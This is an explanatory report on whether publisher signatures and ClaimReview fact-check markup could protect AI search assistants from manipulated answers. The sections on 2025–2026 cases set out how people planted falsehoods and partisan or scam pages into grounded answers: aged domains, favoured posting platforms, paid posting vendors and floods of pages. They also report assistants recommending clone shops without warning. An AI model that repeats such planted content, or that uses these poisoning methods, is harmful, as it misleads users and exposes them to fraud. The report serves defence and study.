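# Publisher provenance and claim markup as a defence against manipulated AI answers

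## How AI systems ground answers, and what markup and signatures can prove

Publishers can attach provenance and claim markup to a web page for software to check. Provenance is a record of where content came from and what people did to it. A publisher can protect this record with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can make. Claim markup identifies, in a fixed machine-readable format, the claim a page examines, who made it and the verdict.

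Publisher provenance and claim markup are older than AI assistants, but they may now help protect assistants' answers from manipulation. Many assistants fetch web pages when they receive a question and base their answer on those pages, usually with citations. Engineers call this grounding. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to change a grounded answer, either by planting a page written for the purpose or by imitating a trusted publisher. How much signatures or markup could help depends on what the assistant does between receiving the question and answering it.

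### From the question to the answer

Suppose a resident of the fictional town of Northport asks an assistant whether the tap water is safe to drink. The local paper, the *Northport Gazette*, has just reported that the latest tests found lead below the legal limit.

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the manual for the search function of its Claude models, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing facts and answers stable matters from its training. A question about a water test therefore calls for a search. The assistant may then send out several queries, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. Through one of these extra queries, a forger's planted page about a "Northport boil-water notice" could reach the answer even if it does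 not rank for the resident's own words.

The queries go to an index, a store of pages that a crawler collected earlier. At this stage the system has the most information about the source. Google says its ranking systems analyse links between pages, signals about whole sites, and the words in domain names, with a correction for domains built to match a query exactly. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) puts relevance first and quality and credibility second. Credibility there includes the reputation of the sites that link to a page, how well the site separates fact from opinion, and whether it reports first-hand or credits its sources. These signals are inferred from a site's appearance and connections, so they don't prove its identity. The *Gazette*, with years of links from the town council, should rank above a clone registered last week. But if the index holds only five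 pages relevant to a small local question, the system may retrieve the clone even if it ranks last.

In most pipelines, an extractor converts each page to plain text, a second program cuts the text into fixed-length passages, or chunks, and the model receives chunks rather than the whole page. In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much information this loses, using English Wikipedia and chunks of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had a grader model quote the fragments of each source page that supported the right answer, then looked for those fragments at every later stage. Extraction lost 1% of the quoted fragments from paragraphs, 16% of those from table cells and 40% of those from figure captions. Later chunks of a page also lost the page's title. The plain-text baseline in *LARAG* (2026), a study of technical documentation, also drops every hyperlink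 and keeps only a file name and an identifier with each chunk's text.

Retrieval then picks candidate chunks, and a slower model re-ranks them. Hua and colleagues traced a pipeline that cut a hundred candidates to fifty and then to three. The right page was among the ten best chunks for 92.7% of the answerable questions, yet the full evidence reached the model for only 59.5%. The re-ranker compares the question with the words of the passage and has no separate input for who published them, so a planted passage that becomes a candidate is ranked on its wording. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies on how pages get into AI answers, found that the most reproducible factors were topical relevance, which a forger can control completely, and position in the model's context.

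The selected passages do come with some information about their sources. The standard method in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) bundles each passage with its source, web address and date. Anthropic's search results include the address, title and age of the page. Microsoft sells a grounding service whose results also include "provenance", a word that can cover anything from a web address to a signed record. Developers can restrict Anthropic's search tool to a list of permitted domains or block particular ones, which gives them crude but working control over sources.

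Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. OpenAI supplies the address and title of each cited page and the position in the answer where the model used it, and Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the cited text. These citations can still be wrong. In a 2023 test by Liu and colleagues, which Martinez reports, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences written by four early products, though this is weak evidence about current ones. The sources also change from day to day. In a 45-day study of four engines by Schulte and colleagues, which Martinez also reviews, the sources an engine used for the same question on different days overlapped by only about 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 means identical lists.

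Someone scanning ordinary search results can skip an odd-looking site, a safeguard that AI answers lack. Bing's *Evolving role of the index*, a post by three members of Microsoft's AI staff, points out that the reader of an AI answer sees several sources merged into one statement and has to open the citations to check any of them. The post also warns that an assistant that silently picks between contradictory sources may confidently assert the wrong one.

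### Structured data, and whether it reaches the model

A web page can also carry facts that its human readers never see. Structured data is the general name for facts about a page in a fixed machine-readable vocabulary. The most common vocabulary is schema.org, which, as Northwestern University's *The Semantic Web* explains, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo created and maintain. The *Gazette* might put these three lines in the source code of its article:

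```
"@type": "NewsArticle",
"headline": "Northport water meets lead limit, tests show",
"publisher": {"@type": "Organization", "name": "Northport Gazette"}
```

The lines sit inside a hidden block in a notation called JSON-LD. A search engine can use them to identify the headline and the publisher's name without inferring them from the page's text. It can also use them to show a rich result, a search result with extra details such as a recipe's cooking time. The owner of a cloned site can copy the same three lines, including the publisher's name.

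Tests of whether assistants see such blocks give conflicting results. Writesonic, a company that tracks how AI models describe brands, planted 62 codes in different parts of one page and asked six assistants to visit it and report what they found. None reported the codes in the JSON-LD or in the page's hidden description, and the title was the only metadata they reliably reported. searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* tested five assistants and likewise found that they ignored the JSON-LD when fetching a page directly. But in *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, Williams-Cook invented a T-shirt company and put its address only in a hidden block of deliberately invalid markup, and assistants told him where the company was when he asked.

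The assistants were most likely working from different copies of the page. An extractor that keeps only visible text discards the block, while a search index may have stored it, as searchVIU notes. Neither result shows an assistant parsing the markup as structured data. A proper parser would have rejected Williams-Cook's block, so ChatGPT and Perplexity must have read the address as ordinary page text. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) gives the same interpretation. In the experiment in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (2026), giving a model schema.org blocks as flat text improved accuracy only slightly, with an effect size of 0.18, just below the conventional threshold for a small effect. Google tells site owners that its AI features require no structured data and that there is no special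 schema.org markup to add for them.

Metadata inside pictures is even harder to get to the model. A news photograph can carry a signed history of its capture and editing (the Content Credentials that some cameras and newsrooms now produce), but that history is stored in the image file, which a text extractor discards. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which lets a model open a particular page, supports only text and PDF documents. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model screenshots of pages instead, which preserves charts and layout. But a screenshot is a new image, so it contains neither the page's hidden markup block nor the metadata of the photographs it shows.

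### A signed article

The *Gazette* would like any reader's program to be able to check that an article came from the *Gazette* and that nobody has changed it since. RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can do this, and with tiny numbers the arithmetic fits on a napkin. The *Gazette* multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. It publishes 33 together with the number 3 as its public key, and keeps a second number, 7, as its secret key. (The pair works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1).)

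1. The *Gazette*'s software computes a fingerprint of the article with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size and gives an unrelated number if even a comma changes. Say the fingerprint is 4.
2. The software raises 4 to the secret power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, and it travels with the article.
3. The reader's program raises 16 to the public power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
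4. The program computes the fingerprint of the article that it actually received. If that is also 4, the signature matches. If someone has changed "below the limit" to "above the limit", the fingerprint comes out as, say, 19, and the check fails.

A forger needs the secret 7 to sign a false article, and can find it by splitting 33 back into 3 and 11. This is easy for 33, but real RSA keys use a product more than 600 digits long, which nobody knows how to split in practice.

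The signature check ties the article to a key but doesn't show who owns the key. A certificate links the key to a name. In it, an issuer vouches that the public key belongs to Northport Gazette Ltd. The issuer signs the certificate with its own key, and the reader's program checks that signature in the same way. The program then checks whether the issuer is on its trust list, the list of issuers or signers that the program's makers have decided to accept. If the issuer is listed, the program reports that Northport Gazette Ltd signed the article. Otherwise, it reports an unknown signer, even if the signatures are valid.

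A forger who edits the signed text fails at step 4, and one who signs the edited text with a new key, under a home-made certificate in the *Gazette*'s name, fails at the trust list. But a forger who registers a company called Northport Gazette News may be able to get a genuine certificate for it. Every check then passes, and the reader has to notice the extra word. A forger can also publish with no signature at all, because a program that rejected unsigned pages would currently reject most of the web.

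Browsers already run a similar check when they open a secure connection to a site. But the site's certificate covers only the connection and the domain name, so a program that later reads a crawler's stored copy of the page cannot repeat the check. A signature on the article itself could still be verified after storage, but not after the page is cut into passages, because the fingerprint covers the whole text and cannot be reproduced from one passage. Software has to verify the article before the extractor processes it, then pass the result along with each passage.

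### Who, whether altered, what, and whether true

Discussions of provenance often conflate four questions about a page: who published it, whether anyone has altered it, what it claims, and whether the claim is true.

A signature gives limited evidence of who published the page and whether anyone has altered it. It shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this text, but not that the holder wrote it. A rival paper could copy the *Gazette*'s article word for word and sign it as its own, and the check would pass.

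Publishers can use claim markup to specify what a page claims. The *Gazette*'s article might discuss several tests, an old scandal and a councillor's accusation, and without markup, software has to work out which of these the article endorses. With ClaimReview, the claim markup format that fact-checkers use, the *Gazette* could state that it examined the councillor's claim that the water contains unsafe levels of lead, and that it rates the claim false. But anyone can write such a verdict and put the *Gazette*'s name on it. Only a signature over the markup, or some other check on where it came from, would show that the verdict is the *Gazette*'s.

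Neither a signature nor markup can show whether the claim is true. If the laboratory mixed up its samples, the *Gazette* could report the result in good faith, sign the article and mark up the claim, and it would pass every check even though the water is unsafe. A resident's anonymous post giving the correct result, with no signature or markup, would fail every check. A signature can help establish truth only indirectly, by letting someone who knows for certain that the *Gazette* published the article draw on what they know of its record. The judgement about that record has to come from elsewhere, whether from a person, a ranking system or a list of vetted publishers.

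Researchers have studied how to poison the pages a system retrieves far more than how to secure them at the source. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by the point in the pipeline where each attack or defence acts. It counts 42 papers on attacks that plant content before retrieval and four on defences at the same point, a category that includes provenance. These counts do not measure how well the defences work, but they suggest that provenance has been tested very little.

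Signing content and stating claims in machine-readable form would make AI answers harder to manipulate only if several conditions were met. Sound cryptography is the easiest of these to achieve. Publishers would also have to adopt the formats, and dishonest ones would have to find them hard to abuse. The result of checking the signatures and markup would have to get past the extractor and the re-ranker, and the model, or the software in front of it, would have to act on that result.

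## How AI answers were manipulated in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2026, journalists, academics and companies had shown many times that a page on the open web could put a false or partisan statement into an AI answer. The cases fall into four types: falsehoods that people publish under their own name, floods of pages, impersonation, and misattributed copies of honest articles.

For each type of manipulation, we can ask what ideal versions of the publisher's tools would have changed. In the ideal case, every honest publisher signs its pages, nobody can get a certificate in someone else's name, and the assistant checks each signature before it reads the page. Markup lists exactly the claims a page makes, and fact-checkers mark up their verdicts in the same way. No real system comes close to this, so if the ideal tools fail against some type of manipulation, better engineering of signatures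 and markup won't stop it either.

### Falsehoods under one's own name

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. According to Germain's account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the line "this is not satire", and for a while the assistants seemed to take it more seriously. Despite Schneier's title, the article almost certainly reached the assistants through search rather than training, because the answers changed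 within a day.

Germain had picked an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic, so he had no competition. When Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos published a rival article that put her first, the assistant she was trying to fool still named Germain. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that his version won because other pages had repeated it by then. One of those pages was his own BBC article, which may have helped the false story even though it said the story was false.

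People also use this method to make money. Germain mentioned a study in which about 44% of the time, when asked for the best product in a category, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women, with Google's AI Overviews supporting his false identity as an American football player.

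One stunt on one topic is weak evidence of how often this works. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested it systematically. A data void is a topic on which the web has little or no information. The team, at New York University Abu Dhabi, invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published a page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each falsehood in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation.

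The choice of host mattered most. Pages on a domain more than six years old surfaced in 78% of Gemini's answers, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. Pages on new domains never surfaced when the team left search engines to find them. When the team submitted them to Google by hand, they surfaced in 14% of Gemini's answers, 30% of Sonar Pro's and 43% of ChatGPT's, the last slightly higher than for the old domain. Sceptical questions drew more warnings about the planted page but did not reliably keep it out of the answer. Of the answers that cited or used a planted page, 73% gave no warning about it.

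Guerra's team ran its own sites, whereas Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University used ordinary accounts on public platforms in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They began in March 2026 by asking ten AI search products a fixed set of questions and recording 17,211 citations. Each product's 20 most cited sites accounted for between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. On average, about eight of a product's ten most cited sites let ordinary users post.

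In April the team posted 27 articles on nine platforms that the products favoured. The articles covered an invented concept, a widely discussed matter of opinion, and an invented product. Each contained distinctive made-up phrases or figures that the team could recognise in an answer. The table gives the results for the first week. For each topic, the percentages cover only the products that cited an article on it, counting from the day each product first did so.

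| Topic | Products citing an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating its made-up details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Matter of opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Across all ten products and the whole week, the rates were much lower, with 17.5% of answers citing an article and 7.5% repeating its details. The team then tried ten more invented topics with three posts each, and nine of the ten surfaced in at least one product, which suggests that the invented concept was not just a lucky pick. Existing discussion probably dilutes a planted post, which would explain the weak result for the opinion topic but not the one for the invented product, which nobody had discussed before.

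A perfect signature would have changed almost nothing here. Germain would have signed the article under his own name, and every check would have passed because he did write it. Software could then have detected that the author and the champion were the same man, but the page already showed that. The main gain would be deterrence, because a swindler who has to sign under a legal name leaves a trail for the police even if the assistant repeats his claims.

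Perfect claim markup might have helped slightly more, because a program could have searched for other pages claiming that Germain won the championship and found none. But a genuine scoop also has no supporting pages on its first day. A fact-checker's marked-up verdict would be better evidence, but nobody had checked the hot-dog story in the 24 hours it took to spread. Even a published check may not be enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and they gave misinformation both before and after it had written about them.

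Today's self-declared provenance doesn't seem to make ChatGPT more likely to retrieve or cite a page. In a side experiment with 282 difficult research questions, Guerra and colleagues compared the pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited with those it passed over. They scored each page for "transparent provenance", which meant a named author or organisation, contact details, a date, and structured data about the publisher. Pages with these features had 12% lower odds of retrieval and no significant difference in citation. The category mixes visible bylines with hidden markup, so the result doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

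### Flooding with many pages

An operator can publish hundreds of pages rather than just one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a case that The Guardian reported in August 2026, in which an Israeli-funded body posed as an American think tank to make chatbots argue Israel's side. In nine days, its website published a hundred "reports" totalling more than half a million words. None had a byline, and 73 appeared within two days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, says an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. It is unclear how far the campaign changed any chatbot's answers.

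Liu and colleagues paid a commercial vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within half an hour, the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. An hour after that, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

The Fudan team tested the effect of volume by posting between 1 and 20 articles about matched invented topics on Sohu, a Chinese platform that many of the products cite. Total citations across the ten products rose from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with twenty, about five times the citations for twenty times the articles. Each quantity used a different topic, so the topics themselves may account for some of the difference.

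Choosing the right platform was far more efficient than publishing more posts. In five matched comparisons, a single article on a favoured platform surfaced in the first round every time, while the matching article on an unfavoured platform did not. The best of the unfavoured platforms needed 20 posts before anything surfaced, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site drew no citations within a week. This fits Guerra's result for new domains. Germain's personal site seems to be an exception, but it was already established and had no competition on its topic.

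Signatures could do more against floods than against single lies, because a flood gains from looking like many sources in agreement. If the fake think tank had signed its hundred reports with one key, software could have counted them as one source. But an operator with a million dollars can register a dozen companies and get a genuine certificate for each. The $14 vendor used a cheaper method, posting from existing accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. A signature from Sohu would prove only that the post appeared on Sohu. To connect the 13 posts, the platforms would have to verify who was behind each account and pass that information on.

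Counting signers also can't help when one page is enough, as it was for Guerra's team.

Claim markup would make repetition easier to spot, because a program could find the same claim on a hundred pages without comparing their wording. It would not distinguish a campaign from a true story that a hundred newspapers have reported. Liu and colleagues suggest also looking at behaviour: near-identical posts on several platforms, posts published close together in time, and accounts that suddenly change subject. They have not tested how well these signs work.

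### Impersonation

The simplest impersonations are cloned shops. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to copies of two British retailers' websites, those of the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley and the furnishings chain Dunelm. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that the clones advertised discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details. Their web addresses included names such as "therussellbromleyofficial".

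Podqi, a company that sells related services, measured the problem more widely and published its results in November 2026. Its testers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. They counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knock-offs. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper against it. Smaller brands fared worst, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to produce a risky link.

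Dunelm is about the best case for signatures in this collection. An assistant asked about Dunelm could accept only pages whose certificate named the company, which would exclude the clone. However, the clone also had the wrong web address, so a reliable list of official shop addresses would have caught it without new cryptography. The assistant lacks a trustworthy link between the brand and its site. Certificates could supply that link for thousands of small brands that no list covers, if those brands got them.

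The Russell & Bromley clone would have been harder to exclude using signatures. The company went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, so there was no official site with signed pages that an assistant could have preferred to the unsigned clone. To exclude the clone, the assistant would have to refuse every unsigned shop, or Next would have to sign a notice that the old site was gone. Even then, a knock-off seller trading under its own name would pass the check.

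Claim markup would add little for any of these shops, because a clone can carry the same markup as the real one.

Fake local newspapers are a subtler kind of impersonation because they imitate a type of publisher, usually without copying a particular one. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

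ChatGPT had the highest rate at 70.8%, followed by Copilot and Perplexity at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7%, Meta AI at 37.5% and Grok at 29.2%. With 168 answers shared among seven chatbots, each rate rests on about 24 answers, so the gap between Meta AI and Grok is only two answers. The overall rate of about half is more reliable, but NewsGuard chose the questions with these sites in mind, so it does not measure how often election answers in general cite fake newspapers.

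The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so flooding may have contributed here too.

A month later, National Public Radio (NPR) found ChatGPT doing the same with another network. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers picked up these sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of the total, when NPR asked about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about one Democratic candidate in Michigan. NPR could not find out who ran it. The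 contrast with Google suggests that an assistant can avoid such sites without signatures, though NewsGuard's figure for Gemini shows that Google doesn't always do so.

Signatures alone would not have exposed these sites. The Kalamazoo Beacon would have signed under its own name, and the check would have passed because no other paper has that name. If the certificate had to name a real person or registered company, NPR would have had someone to contact, although a new company with a generic name could meet that requirement.

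Readers may not learn who is behind a site even when that information is public. On 7 August 2026 the Juneau Independent reported that American Independent Media was behind a new site called The Alaska Independent, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. Such information was therefore on the open web weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, yet only one of the 168 answers called a cited site partisan. An assistant needs to recognise what an owner's name implies and include that in its answer.

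The Beacon also labels its pages "news articles" in its source code. Even perfect claim markup might not have exposed the deception, because every sentence in a story about a candidate's housing policy can be accurate. The site misled readers by choosing to run 16 stories about one person and hiding its sponsor, and markup that lists a page's claims one by one doesn't record either.

### Misattributed copies

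An AI assistant can credit the wrong source even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy, because the researchers chose excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

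DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages, often because the tool had made up the address. Some tools cited copies instead of the original articles. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated versions for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, despite Perplexity's partnership with the paper, and the free version of Perplexity linked to an unofficial copy for one. Although USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News version of a USA Today article.

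The researchers ran each query once, and few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. The products have also changed greatly since early 2025, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to current ones.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that when researchers repeated queries in ChatGPT, the sites it cited changed less than the exact URLs. This suggests that a reader who repeats a query is more likely to see the same publisher again than the same article.

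Apart from cloned shops, copied articles are the problem here that signatures would help with most. If the Texas Tribune's signature stayed attached to its article on Yahoo News, software could credit the Tribune wherever it found the text. If a scraper stripped the signature, an assistant that had retrieved both versions could prefer the signed original. If the scraper instead signed the copy as its own work, the assistant would need a trustworthy record of which signature came first. Claim markup would not help, because an original and its copy make the same claims.

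But a signature can't correct a web address that a model has made up, and opening the link before showing it would catch that mistake more simply. Under a licensing deal, an AI company typically gets articles directly from the publisher, which is close to perfect provenance. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had such a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten Chronicle excerpts in the test, and gave no address for that one. OpenAI may not have been using the articles it got directly for search at the time, but if it was, knowing the source with certainty did not lead to a correct citation.

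Assistants can also keep citing articles after the publisher deletes them. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their articles on the eleventh day and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao went on citing the deleted articles about the invented concept until the test ended. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, found that these agents share stored copies of pages across user accounts, so one user's answer can rest on a copy fetched for somebody else. A signature on a stored copy would still match after the publisher had withdrawn the article, because deleting the page doesn't change the signed text. The assistant would have to check with the publisher to find out that an article had been withdrawn or corrected.

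## ClaimReview, the markup for fact checks, 2015 to 2026

Claim markup could help against planted falsehoods mainly by giving programs fact-checkers' verdicts in a form they can find and read. Fact-checkers have published these verdicts since 2015 in a schema.org format called ClaimReview. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, developed the format with schema.org, Google and Google's offshoot Jigsaw, according to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026). Google showed the verdicts in search results worldwide from April 2017, then began removing them in June 2025. Fact-checkers still produce ClaimReview records, and some of the people behind the format hope AI assistants will use them.

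### One record, field by field

Suppose Ada Brandt, a councillor in Northport, told a meeting on 9 March 2026 that the town's tap water contained unsafe levels of lead. The *Gazette* compared her claim with the latest tests and found it false. It could put this record in a hidden block on the page that carries its fact check:

```
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "ClaimReview",
  "url": "https://northportgazette.example/lead-check",
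  "claimReviewed": "Northport's tap water contains unsafe levels of lead",
  "author": {"@type": "Organization", "name": "Northport Gazette"},
  "itemReviewed": {
    "@type": "Claim",
    "author": {"@type": "Person", "name": "Ada Brandt"},
    "datePublished": "2026-03-09",
    "appearance": {
      "@type": "CreativeWork",
      "url": "https://northportcouncil.example/minutes-9-march"
    }
  },
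  "reviewRating": {
    "@type": "Rating",
    "ratingValue": 1,
    "worstRating": 1,
    "bestRating": 5,
    "alternateName": "False"
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the vocabulary and the type of record. `url` is the address of the full fact check, and `claimReviewed` is a short summary of the claim. Google's manual for publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, recommends keeping the summary under 75 characters so that it fits on a phone screen.

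The record has two `author` fields. The outer one names the fact-checker, and the one inside `itemReviewed` names the person who made the claim. A publisher that mixed them up would attribute the councillor's claim to the *Gazette*. The other fields inside `itemReviewed` give the date of the claim and a place where it appeared, in this case the council's minutes.

`reviewRating` holds the verdict as a number, on a scale the publisher chooses, and as words in `alternateName`. Google displayed only the words. It required `url`, `claimReviewed` and a rating in words, recommended the other properties, and told publishers without a numerical scale to leave the number blank.

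Publishers word their verdicts differently, so a program that combines their records has to convert the verdicts to a common scale. *A misinformation playbook* did this for 214,646 claims in 51 languages, checked between January 2019 and April 2024. It grouped "Misleading" and "Mostly False" with "False", and classed "Half True" and "Missing Context" as unclear. By this sorting, 76.3% of the claims were false, 19.4% were unclear and 4.3% were true. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that they suspect are wrong, so the records can help a program reject false claims but will rarely help it confirm true ones. The lack of a record is almost no evidence about whether a claim is true.

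The record has no signature and the publisher fills in every field, so nothing in it proves who wrote it. The best evidence of its origin is the domain where a crawler found it. Google required the address in `url` to be on the same domain as the page carrying the record, or on a subdomain. A cloned site could still copy the *Gazette*'s record, keep the *Gazette*'s name and change `url` to its own address. A program could detect this by comparing the domain with a list of known publishers' domains, but not by relying on the name. Once somebody copies the record into a dataset, the dataset's users also have to trust whoever compiled it.

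### Google's rules on eligibility

Any publisher could write a record, so its value in search results depended on which sites Google trusted. When Google extended the feature to Search worldwide, Kosslyn and Yu (2017) announced in *Fact Check now available in Google Search and News around the world* that only publishers an algorithm rated as authoritative would qualify. The announcement did not explain how the algorithm rated authority. Google could also ignore the markup of any site that did not meet its standards. It did not settle disagreements between fact-checkers, and a results page could show two publishers with different verdicts on the same claim.

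From October 2018, publishers could also submit a record through a web form, the Fact Check Markup Tool. At first, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which vets fact-checkers against a code of principles, decided who could use it. Later, Google opened the form to anyone listed as a user of the site in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. That check confirmed a person's connection to the site without assessing whether its fact checks were honest. The form's records went into a public feed at Data Commons, an open-data project that Google helped to start. *New Source of ClaimReview Markup for Data Commons Feed* (Shapiro and Baumgartner, 2019) describes a new way for publishers' software to submit records directly and lists Bing and Facebook among the format's users.

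By September 2020, Google had put all its eligibility rules in one document, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Fact Check Guidelines* (2020) reproduced. Among the main ones were these:

- A site needed several pages with ClaimReview markup. A single page on a personal site, like Germain's hot-dog article, would not have qualified.
- The markup had to agree with the article. A publisher could not give Google the verdict "true" while telling its readers "false".
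- Readers had to be able to see which claim the article examined, what it concluded, and which sources and methods it used.
- The site had to meet Google News's standards for accountability, transparency and honest presentation of itself.

Google added three more rules that month. A site now needed a corrections policy or some way for readers to report errors. Campaigns, parties and elected officials could no longer use the feature. The claim also had to come from an identifiable source other than the fact-checker, so a site could not invent a claim to refute it or rate its own statements true.

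In July 2021 Google also limited each page to one ClaimReview record. Until then, an article about a televised debate could carry a separate record for every statement it checked. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fact Check Guidelines Now Disallows Multiple ClaimReview Per Page* (2021) reports that a page with more than one would no longer be eligible for the standard fact-check display. The limit made it clearer which article supported which verdict, but a fact-checker who covered ten statements in one article had to split it or lose the display.

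These rules required a site to look and behave like a fact-checker, but not to reach correct verdicts. The algorithm assessed the site's reliability. The penalty for breaking the rules was also mild, because if Google took manual action against a page's structured data, it ignored the markup but could keep the page in its results.

The rules also applied only to Google's own products, including Fact Check Explorer, its search engine for fact checks. Any other program that reads the markup straight from the web has to do its own vetting.

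### Adoption

Many fact-checkers were slow to adopt ClaimReview even though it was free. In 2019 Full Fact spoke to 77 organisations about ClaimReview and automation (*How we spoke to 77 fact checkers and helped 21 of them*). Most saw the value of the markup, but they did not want to fill in a separate form for every article and had no developers to build the fields into their publishing systems. One organisation was close to losing its website because its former developers were holding it hostage. Several asked whether the markup would bring more readers, but neither Full Fact nor the fact-checkers knew.

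Full Fact therefore released a plugin for the publishing software WordPress. It estimated that 169 of the 268 known fact-checking organisations used WordPress or had used it. By the end of the project, 21 fact-checkers were using the plugin and another 18 planned to. Two years later, *Towards a Novel Benchmark for Automatic Generation of ClaimReview Markup* (2021) found that barely half of fact-checkers had adopted the format, and proposed that AI write the records for the rest.

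Adoption was higher, but not universal, among organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) had vetted. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2023* (2024) shows the share using ClaimReview falling from 69% (about 63 of 91 respondents) to 60% (82 of 137). The fall probably reflects the larger survey rather than fact-checkers abandoning the markup. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) again gives 60%, with 29.3% not using it and 10.7% unsure.

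Counts of ClaimReview records vary widely. Google's library held over 40,000 fact checks in December 2019. In July 2025, Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that runs the IFCN, put the total at more than 250,000 tagged fact checks. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test set for automated fact-checking, gathered about 398,000 records dating back to 2016 from Google's Explorer, Data Commons and publishers' own pages.

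The Duke Reporters' Lab counted about 40,500 tagged articles in the first five months of 2024 and 38,000 in the same months of 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). At that rate, fact-checkers would tag more than 250,000 articles in under three years, so Poynter's total is either too low or a count of something narrower.

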